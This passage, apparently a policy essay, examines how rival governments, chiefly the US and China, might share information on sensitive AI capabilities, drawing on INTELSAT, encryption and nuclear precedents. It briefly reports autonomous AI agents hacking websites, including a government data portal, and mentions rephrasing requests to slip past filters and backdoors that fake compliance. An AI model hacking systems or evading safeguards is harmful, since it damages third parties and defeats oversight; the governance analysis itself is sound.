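# Designing international technical cooperation on sensitive AI capabilities

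## Background: what countries share about restricted technology, and what they hold back

International technical cooperation on restricted technology is the exchange of knowledge, or joint work, between technical staff of different countries on matters their governments would normally keep secret. A political declaration, by contrast, requires no contact between technical staff. Rivals have cooperated in this way for decades, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, governments let other states fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, using sensors with a resolution agreed in advance.

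Governments and companies now face a similar choice over sensitive AI capabilities. These are AI systems, or knowledge about them, that a government or company restricts because they could give military, intelligence or criminal advantage, such as the ability to break into computer networks. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American developer OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia had no say in how the company contained its agents, which is a reason to share information about such incidents. But the people best able to explain an incident like this would also be explaining a capability that others want.

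### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Scholars have not agreed on what these three words mean, so Bucknall and colleagues give their own definitions. Coordination means several parties acknowledge a common view, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. Collaboration means the parties pursue a shared goal together. For example, the American and British AI security institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

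Cooperation covers both, so it is the safer word for an arrangement that could still become either. One example is the AI dialogue that the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Technical cooperation is narrower because it requires technical staff to exchange or work on something, so the Seoul statement counts as cooperation but not as technical cooperation.

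### What there is to share

Six kinds of information about sensitive AI could cross a border, and they differ a good deal in who has them and what they reveal.

| What a country could share | Who usually holds it | What sharing could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The company that runs the model, and the victim | Details of the model, and gaps in the victim's defences |
| Test methods | Companies and AI security institutes; government laboratories for weapons-related tests | Ways to get more out of a model, and classified knowledge about weapons |
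| Test results | The developer, and any outside tester it admits | How far ahead or behind a model is, and where it fails |
| Safeguards | The developer | How to get round them |
| Training methods | The developer | How to build a more capable model |
| Model weights | The developer, unless it publishes them | The model itself |

Incident reports are harder to share than they look. Although they describe events and not designs, a useful report has to say which system did what and how. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats the exposure of proprietary model information and operational data as a central obstacle to sharing such details. It proposes that companies anonymise and aggregate reports, or release them in tiers to trusted peers, through a dedicated body like those other industries use to share warnings about cyberattacks. Public databases are a poor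 substitute because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, they rely on news articles and so miss incidents the press didn't cover. A common reporting standard would have to specify which types and sizes of incident to report, and who receives which facts.

Test methods range from harmless to very sensitive. General testing software, such as the British institute's *Inspect* or Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, probably exposes nothing that a state needs to protect. Elicitation techniques are more sensitive. Testers use them to get the best possible performance out of a model, which shows what it could do for a determined user. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which markedly improved results on many tasks. Testers found the instruction valuable, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. A tester who shares a good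 elicitation technique may therefore be sharing a way to improve models. A graded test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure their progress.

The risk of sharing test results depends mostly on what was tested. Results on a model's tendency to produce false or biased content carry little risk, while results on offensive cyber skills can affect national security. Results reveal less know-how than methods do, but a rival can still use them to judge how advanced the other side is.

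Safeguards include the filters and monitors around a model, the training that makes it refuse certain requests, and the protection of its weights. Bucknall and colleagues argue that countries could develop common standards for securing weights, even though companies have to keep their actual security measures confidential. Countries did this for cryptography through the International Organization for Standardization, and each kept its own implementation. Discussing standards can still reveal a vulnerability that somebody has not yet fixed.

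Training methods meant to make a system safer can also make it more capable, a side effect called capability spillover. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This can make a model both safer and better at its tasks, so a government that shares such a method for safety cannot withhold the performance gain.

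Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A country that shares them has little left to hold back, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Partners can test a model together without exchanging copies, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that closer joint exercises may require privileged access to the model and the testing systems, and that a partner could compromise either.

### Why companies hold most of it

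State programmes produced nuclear weapon designs, so governments already had the information when they considered discussing it with other countries. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, using their own staff and computers they own or rent. The companies therefore create the weights, training methods, safeguards and first test results, and a government learns what the law requires them to disclose and what they volunteer.

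Companies' voluntary commitments to share information are loosely worded. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a later document in which a developer describes what it would do if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The developer "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities, and what it tells them "may" include characteristics of the model, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, so the company still decides whether to tell them and how much. It scored 50% on information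 sharing in that evaluation because of words like "may" and "aim to".

A government can promise a foreign partner things that it does not have. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that he expected to exchange with China best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Developers know those practices at least as well as officials do. Governments do hold some of what testing requires, chiefly knowledge about weapons and about the weak points of national infrastructure. A serious test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs both the company's model and the state's expertise, so the company and the state both have to consent.

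Commercial secrecy has limited security agreements before. The United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a set of case studies on arms control and export control.

### The sharing dilemma

A country that helps another reduce a shared danger can also reveal how its own systems work or where they are weak. Suppose two rival countries want to estimate how much damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to their digital infrastructure. A good estimate may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and a country that shares accurate details gives its rival something close to a list of targets.

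The receiver has similar worries. Its questions show which problems it has not solved, and the tool it accepts may contain a backdoor, a hidden way in that the supplier can use later. Bucknall and colleagues raise this possibility for jointly built infrastructure and for jointly built checking mechanisms, where a backdoor could let one party fake compliance.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal observe that states are reluctant to disclose vital information that could make them more vulnerable. They also count reducing uncertainty among participants as a major function of institutions. These two observations are in tension, because states reduce each other's uncertainty by disclosing the kind of information they are reluctant to share.

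The dilemma eases when a country can explain a protective device without explaining the thing it protects. Bucknall and colleagues say this was true of early permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared their basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Among AI safeguards, a filter that sits outside a model is fairly separable from it, but a training method that changes the model is not.

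A simple model from game theory shows how the choice of what to share affects whether an exchange lasts. Let R be what each side gains per round while both share honestly, T the larger gain from one round of taking and giving nothing, and P the smaller gain per round after the exchange has collapsed. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next round relative to the present one. Honest sharing without end is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating once and then living with the collapse is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

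δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With invented values of R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the minimum value of δ is 0.5. If T rises to 13, the minimum rises to 0.83, and only a government that cares a great deal about the future will stay honest. Koremenos and colleagues use this minimum to measure how severe the "enforcement problem" is. A common format for incident reports contains almost nothing worth stealing, so T stays close to R, but access to weights or training methods can make T very high.

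Koremenos and colleagues assume that future gains are generally large enough to support cooperation, and they set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. If a government were convinced that a short lead in AI would decide the whole contest, its situation would be close to the crises they exclude, so their argument might not apply.

### Five features of an institution

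Koremenos and colleagues define an institution as any explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate to require, forbid or authorise behaviour. It needs no headquarters or staff, so an agreed warning line between two capitals qualifies. They describe institutions by five features. The security agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied illustrate these features well, and trade and Antarctica provide some additional examples.

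- **Membership** is who belongs: New START, the nuclear arms treaty, had two parties, while 193 states belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.
- **Scope** is which issues the arrangement covers: a 1965 agreement between the United States and Canada dealt only with trade in cars and car parts.
- **Centralisation** is whether a single body carries out common tasks: the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention leaves states to report on themselves.
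- **Control** is how members take decisions: states with advanced nuclear technology have 13 of the 35 seats on the atomic agency's board, and the full membership elects the other 22.
- **Flexibility** is how the rules adapt to new circumstances: for its first thirty years the Antarctic Treaty could change only by unanimous consent, and after that any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

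The article then offers conjectures linking these features to the problems states face. The most relevant to AI is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own and others' actions. A state that commits rigidly may find that the bargain has turned against it, but if it refuses to commit, it loses the gains from cooperating. A clause that allows revision lets it keep those gains and limit its losses if the bargain turns out badly. Few technologies are as hard to predict over five years as AI, which is a reason for short terms and regular review.

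However, each renegotiation of a flexible agreement lets a member hold up the bargain to enlarge its own share. This problem grows with the number of parties, so a companion conjecture is that flexibility decreases as numbers rise. It therefore matters a lot who counts as a party. Two governments can revise an agreement fairly easily, but revision becomes harder if the companies that hold the information are also parties, while the technology keeps changing just as fast.

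Other conjectures cover the remaining features. States that are unsure what their partners really want will tend to restrict membership, because a demanding entry requirement keeps out those who do not mean to cooperate. States that are unsure what their partners are doing will tend to want a central body that collects information. Risk-averse states that cannot foresee consequences will want a veto. Where the temptation to cheat is strong, covering more issues can help, since a cheated party can retaliate on another issue, but failure on one issue may then end cooperation on the others.

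Koremenos and colleagues did not derive these working hypotheses formally, and each one relates a single problem to a single feature while holding everything else constant. Some of them conflict. For example, a strong temptation to cheat calls for fewer members, but a dispute over who gains most calls for more. A designer who faces both problems has to address one of them another way, such as by widening the agenda.

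### What counts as success

A design should be judged by what the partners actually shared and whether the exchange survived. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* assesses information sharing between companies by looking for material that goes beyond public disclosure, and the same strict standard suits governments. The Chinese and American leaders promised greater cooperation on AI at Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but under this standard the promise does not count as sharing until technical staff receive something they did not already have.

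An agreement can outlast the exchange of information under it, so its survival doesn't prove that the exchange continues. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light through defectors rather than information shared between members. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's arsenals and receive regular data about them. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, as Wasil and colleagues record, but neither could any longer inspect the other's arsenal.

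## Choosing past cases that resemble AI closely enough to learn from

Designers of an AI exchange can consult many precedents, but nearly all involve technology that differs from AI in ways that affected the outcome. For example, American and Russian weapons laboratories could exchange knowledge about warhead safety partly because their governments owned both the warheads and the laboratories. That precedent is less useful to a government when private companies own the AI.

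### Five questions for any precedent

1. Who owns the technology? The owner has to consent to sharing.
2. Can a recipient copy what it gets at no cost? If so, the supplier can't take it back or limit how many people end up with it.
3. Can the supplier separate safety help from capability? If not, every exchange also makes the partner stronger.
4. Can outsiders see how a country uses the technology? If they can, a supplier has a chance of noticing when a partner turns civilian help to military ends.
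5. How fast does shared knowledge go out of date? Rapid ageing makes a leak less costly, but it also means that a single transfer soon loses its value and technical staff have to keep meeting.

The answers for four precedents and for AI are roughly as follows. INTELSAT was the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

| | Nuclear weapons safety | Civil nuclear power | INTELSAT | Encryption standards | AI |
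|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Governments | Governments and licensed companies | Governments and telecommunications bodies, jointly | Nobody owns the standard; companies and agencies own the products | Mostly companies |
| Free to copy? | Procedures yes, devices no | Know-how yes, plants and fuel no | Ground-station designs yes, satellites and launchers no | Yes | Weights, methods and tests yes, chips no |
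| Safety separable from capability? | Yes for storage, less so for parts inside a weapon | Partly, since fuel plants can also make bomb material | From missiles yes, from military communications no | No, the protection is the capability | Yes for outside filters, often no for training methods |
| Use visible to outsiders? | Storage sites partly, warheads no | Only with inspectors | Ground stations yes, purpose of the traffic no | Hardly | Data centres yes, what they run no |
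| Out of date within | Decades | Decades | Years | Decades, unless someone breaks it | Months |

A precedent can be useful without matching AI on every row, as long as it matches on the rows that the borrowed feature depended on. An arrangement that was safe because nobody could copy the hardware won't be safe for model weights, which can be copied, however similar the politics.

AI differs most from nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied. A country that learns how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive and hard to make, but someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. Several scholars therefore propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that even supporters of this idea see limits to the comparison, because chips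 aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model.

How quickly controls go out of date affects which institutions can manage them. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments coordinate their export controls on weapons and on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues record accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists. A list that can be updated only by consensus may still be useful for machine tools, but an AI list could be obsolete before the next annual meeting. Even a simple limit on the computing power used to train a model goes out of date quickly. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and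 that a model that reasons for longer when answering can gain abilities without further training.

### What INTELSAT shared and what it withheld

INTELSAT began in 1964 with an interim agreement between the United States and a group of mostly allied countries. It shared its ground station designs widely. American and British engineers ran seminars on topics ranging from signal interference to the technical books each station should keep. By 1979 INTELSAT ground stations were operating in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania.

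Launch technology was more sensitive, because a site that can launch a satellite can be adapted to launch a long-range missile. Until 1983 every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Cape Canaveral in Florida, and the United States restricted exports of important launch components. The consortium also prohibited military use of its satellites. The division between shared and withheld technology was imperfect. In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling ground-station equipment to China because it would improve the Chinese military's internal communications. Withholding launch technology also gave France a reason to build it. France disliked depending on American launches and developed its own launchers in French Guiana.

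A government could copy this division for AI by keeping a model's weights at home and letting a partner use the model over a network, so that the partner gets the service without the means of producing it. However, the satellites stayed in orbit under the operator's control, while a single theft of the weights would permanently end this protection.

INTELSAT's legal structure may transfer better. Governments signed one agreement on the system's aims, and a telecommunications body chosen by each government signed a second, under which it paid for and operated its share. AI has a similar split between the governments that make promises and the companies that hold the knowledge. A second agreement would bind companies to working rules without giving them a vote on the governments' agreement. But the telecommunications bodies expected to earn money from the network, and an AI company asked to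 explain its safeguards to a foreign government would need some other reason to sign.

The American lead in communications satellites also helped. The United States was years ahead and didn't fear Soviet competition in that field, so it could set generous terms for sharing. Comsat, the private American corporation that managed the early network, held about 60% of the votes, and European complaints brought that down to 40% in the negotiations that ended in 1973. Rivals who believe they are nearly level in AI have no such lead to make sharing feel safe.

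The INTELSAT seminars changed as the technology became more complicated. Station operators had complained that the early seminars were lectures with no chance to ask about their own problems. When new satellites in 1979 and 1980 required changes to antennas across the network, the seminars had to become more interactive and local. AI safeguards also need to be fitted to particular systems, so documents alone probably won't be enough. INTELSAT remained an intergovernmental body until its privatisation in 2001, which makes it one of the longer-lived precedents.

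### Why encryption could be public

Encryption is an example of how countries can cooperate openly on a security technology. Cryptographers around the world publicly tried to break the designs competing to become the Advanced Encryption Standard. The winning design now protects most of the world's financial transactions, while governments use separate systems for classified messages.

Publication did little harm because a good cipher stays secure even when everybody knows how it works. Only the key, which each user chooses, has to stay secret. Most AI safeguards lack this property. For example, somebody who knows exactly what a filter looks for can rephrase a request to get past it. The open approach therefore suits only general testing software and safeguards that still work after publication, such as methods for proving that a file is unaltered.

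Intelligence agencies also subverted part of the encryption work at the International Organization for Standardization. A common standard is an attractive target because one hidden weakness affects everyone who adopts it, and the same would be true of a common AI safeguard. Wide outside scrutiny makes such sabotage harder, which is a reason to publish whatever can safely be published.

### Telling military from civilian use

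Political scientists have a more developed theory of how a technology's nature affects cooperation. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost all technology is dual-use, so this can't explain why states manage to limit some weapons but not others. They look at two other properties instead.

The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether they are developed differently, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Even small overlaps cause trouble. For example, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had identical first stages, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited only the SS-20.

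The other property, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when a technology is cheap and has many applications. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. In the theory, which draws on earlier work by Coe and Vaynman, states therefore face a trade-off between showing that they are complying and hiding weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

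| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | States need close inspection and can tolerate it: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where states reject most options: cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to the nuclear industry. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so an inspector who visits one learns little about tanks or aircraft.

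Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 arms technologies, divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They rated 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of them, biological weapons, did produce a treaty, though without any means of verification. For another, motor vehicles, the data show no serious attempt at limits. The evidence for the prediction of failure therefore comes mainly from cyber weapons, drones and satellites.

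The theory's forecast for AI is bleak. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, so telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. States will refuse that access because they use the same methods throughout their armed forces and industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, which requires less access but allows a response only after the harm has occurred.

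This forecast concerns agreements to limit weapons and shouldn't be applied directly to technical exchange, as the history of satellites suggests. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, partly because the Soviet side wanted to include the Space Shuttle and neither government could prove what its spacecraft were for. In those same years, the Soviet Union was using INTELSAT ground stations. The difficulty of detecting cheating matters less in an exchange because each side chooses what to hand over, whereas a limit requires each side to verify what the other does everywhere. The risk of disclosure remains, and it grows whenever the exchange includes access to a working model.

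A technology can also move from one zone to another over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. A designer should compare AI with a technology at a particular date, because the lessons from missiles in 1964 differ from those in 1972.

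States might also deliberately move AI out of the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The cartel would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from markets. Members would need to trust each other a good deal, and a government that wants to hide a military system would have a strong reason to omit the watermark.

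Data centres are easier to see than models. Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology because they are large, fixed in place and use a lot of power, but one cluster of chips may serve a commercial product, a research project and an intelligence agency. By examining a cluster, inspectors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

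### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People draw precedents for AI from nuclear history more than from any other field, and critics think they do so too often. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the American and Chinese governments both made a "category error" in statements they issued in July 2025, by treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. NIPP sees AI as a general-purpose technology and thinks the real contest is over chips, factories and talent.

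Other critics argue that the arrival of a dangerous AI may be harder to notice than that of the atomic bomb. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that a rival's first superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would probably give no comparable signal. Its effects might also spread over years, whereas Hiroshima made the danger of the atomic bomb obvious in a day. Another difference is that AI safety involves controlling a system that may not do what its makers intended, as well as controlling people, which is ultimately what nuclear security is about.

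Hatz offers the fullest defence of learning from nuclear history. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI and sorted them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic because regulators can adapt existing practices such as incident reporting. Those on institutions are more sceptical. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of these stress that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that governments disagree about the risks.

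She mainly argues that an analogy can be useful without being a template. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help analysts describe exactly how AI differs. It makes ambitious ideas respectable, because officials seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. It also shows mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works in the review concludes that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

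This defence is persuasive about nuclear history as a source of concepts and policy ideas, but it overstates the value of that history as a warning. A nuclear failure is a warning about AI only if its cause is also present in AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant because a country that is behind in AI has the same reason as the Soviet Union had to distrust a rule that would lock in its disadvantage. Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project is also relevant, because AI companies struggle to keep secrets from determined states. The failures of nuclear inspectors are less informative, because the inspectors were looking for physical material.

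The review also can't show whether the analogy is worth using, because Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI. A scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend would not appear among the 43. She does report that some of the scholars worry about drawing conclusions from a single case and about biases in the historical record. As AI has advanced, the literature has moved from the 1940s towards later treaties and inspections, and she suggests that the best analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

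Wasil and colleagues draw on more than one technology by comparing the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START nuclear treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement. For each, they examine what it was for, what powers it had, who governed it and who broke the rules. They conclude that verification is essential, that powerful states expect extra influence, that members weigh transparency against secrecy, that rules must adapt to new technology, and that shared benefits attract members.

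The evidence for verification is more mixed than the first conclusion implies. The biological convention had no inspectors and missed the Soviet programme. The atomic agency had inspectors, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Inspection was useful there mainly for checking a tip. The last of the five conclusions is the most useful for designing technical exchanges, because the help these bodies give their members with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy is itself technical cooperation.

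So the objection to counting and capping is a serious one for an AI arms treaty, but much less so for an exchange on incident reports or testing, which doesn't involve counting. Daley makes a similar distinction when he calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control can help us think about what a monitor can see and what a host reveals, but it doesn't show that rivals will want restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and rivals racing for a lasting AI monopoly may have no similar reason to agree.

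### The exchanges that outsiders never hear about

Any lesson from past exchanges depends on which ones became public. Suppose governments ran 40 secret exchanges and half of them worked. If 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures become public, a historian will find 12 successes and 4 failures, and will conclude that three in four exchanges succeed. Scandal can have the opposite effect, because an accusation of spying attracts more attention than ten years of useful meetings. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so a success rate based on published cases is a very unreliable estimate of the true rate.

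The harms of a past exchange are harder to find than its benefits. Participants can describe a fence they built or a workshop they held, but a government that learned a secret during the exchange has strong reason not to disclose it. The absence of reported leaks is therefore weak evidence that an exchange was safe.

The surviving record also covers one side better than the other. Vaynman and Volpe base much of their account of missiles and satellites on declassified American documents, which show what American officials believed about Soviet technology more clearly than what Soviet officials feared. Hatz searched for works in English. A Chinese or Russian participant might give a different account of why an exchange worked, or deny that it worked.

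A designer can reduce the bias by listing the cases before looking at how they turned out. Vaynman and Volpe did this with arms technologies, using histories of failed negotiations as well as the texts of agreements signed between 1816 and 2010. For AI, that would mean including exchanges that one government proposed and the other refused, and interviewing staff from both countries where possible. Pairs of similar cases with different outcomes are especially informative. The missile freeze that failed in 1964 and the missile limits that succeeded in the 1970s involved the same two rivals and the same weapon, so a designer can ask what changed in between.

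## Deciding whether to cooperate, and on which AI topics

A government can study past exchanges closely and still decide not to start its own. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire comes close to recommending deciding against one. He led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council.

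### The case for refusing

McGuire's main concern is the American lead. He puts China about eight months behind in AI and expects it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He thinks stricter controls on chip exports could widen the gap to 18 or even 24 months. If he is right, the United States grows stronger by waiting, and anything it gives away in an exchange reduces that advantage.

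He also believes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology it needs. His evidence is the official 2024 dialogue in Geneva, where American technical experts described the greatest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. The episode shows that China wanted chips, but since diplomats are poorly placed to collect technical secrets, it is better evidence that talks can be useless than that they leak secrets.

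Talks can also take the place of action. McGuire thinks an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify, so a government might accept a promise and relax even though nothing has changed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Both leaders can present it as progress even though nobody can check whether their armed forces follow it.

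Another objection is that even help purely with safety can encourage the recipient to take more risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that "seatbelts and brakes" can let a driver go faster. American officials worried that giving Pakistan permissive action links, and so firmer control over its nuclear weapons, might encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. Likewise, making an AI system more reliable could lead an army to use it where it would otherwise have waited.

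Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) warns of commercial risks, citing a 2006 agreement that brought the American company Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor to China. The example is a reason to be careful about joint ventures, but it has little bearing on exchanging safety knowledge, because a reactor is a capability in itself.

The country that is behind in AI has its own reasons to refuse to cooperate. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, argues that arms control language could be used to write existing technological gaps into international rules. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for regulating AI.

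Chinese officials could also worry about American intelligence gathering. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who values talks because they show Washington how China is developing AI and where it is failing. She asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for American participation, but it might discourage Chinese officials from taking part.

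### The case for cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues identify several reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology. Some dangers are beyond any one government's control, such as money laundering through cryptocurrency, which the United States and China agreed in 2024 to fight together. A country that leads in a technology may share a safety device to protect itself, as the United States did with permissive action links. Rivals may want to avoid misreading each other, which was the purpose of the Open Skies flights. They may also share the cost of a very expensive project, such as the International Space Station.

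Sharing costs is the least convincing of these reasons to cooperate on AI, since the leading companies already pay for their own research and compete with one another. Sharing costs also doesn't guarantee good results. ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, is nine years behind schedule.

Danger that crosses borders is a much better reason to cooperate. McGuire accepts that a terrorist group with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. Secrecy also gives only temporary protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. A dangerous capability that one company controls today may therefore be available everywhere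 within a year. RAND replies that a lead of a few months could still be valuable if AI progress becomes much faster.

Other arguments for cooperation are about the dangers of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before stronger ones arrive. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military power has an incentive to attack the leader before the leader gains that power.

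Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an American race for AI dominance with an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the race high-risk for losing control of AI, for war, and for harmful conditions becoming permanent, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate the halt low-risk for the first two and medium-risk for the third. These ratings are their own, and the institute they work for favours a halt.

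Arguments against racing support slowing down, which is a much bigger step than technical cooperation. Two governments could agree on a format for incident reports without delaying any models. But any agreement to slow down would need a way to check compliance, and technical staff can work on that before either government wants such an agreement. McGuire's objection that nobody could verify an agreement is therefore also a reason to start research on verification.

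In practice, the two camps are closer than their headlines suggest. McGuire accepts a dialogue limited to safety, as long as the United States tightens its export controls at the same time. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are more hopeful about talks, but they also want to exclude export controls and access to American models from the negotiations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop advanced AI together without China, and suggests that this project could also become the main place for rivals to monitor each other, as they do under arms control agreements.

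Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at a Beijing university, takes for granted that the two countries should cooperate and sees the challenge as finding where cooperation is practical. That is mostly right, because the danger of an exchange depends heavily on its topic. A government should still refuse to cooperate if its partner demands looser export controls as a condition of talks, since the harm from that concession could easily outweigh the benefit of the exchange.

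### Four risks of cooperating on safety

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a government should consider before it works with a rival on AI safety.

**Cooperation can advance the global frontier of dangerous capability.** If two countries worked together to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard example of capability spillover, they might get models that behave better but are also more useful to criminals. RAND describes two less direct routes. Someone can repurpose a safety tool, for instance by using a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack. Safety research can also produce an insight that other researchers apply later. Interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. Bucknall and colleagues add that if the capability is dangerous enough, a government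 may decide not to do the research even on its own.

**Cooperation can help a rival in particular.** More efficient designs especially help developers who are short of chips, so Chinese companies under export controls could gain more from them than American companies. Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, founded in 1998, shows how ordinary research can help a rival and the whole field at once. Its first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

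**Cooperation can expose sensitive information.** An inspector who visits a data centre to confirm how many chips it holds may also see which security systems protect it. The problem grows with the complexity of the technology being shared. Ding's study of nuclear cooperation, as Hatz summarises it, found that sharing more complex safety technologies takes closer contact and more trust.

**Cooperation can give a partner opportunities to do harm.** A partner could use computers provided for safety research to build a cyberweapon, or hide a weakness in software that both sides will run. Writing a list of test questions together gives a partner far less access than testing an unreleased model together.

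### Which research areas look safest

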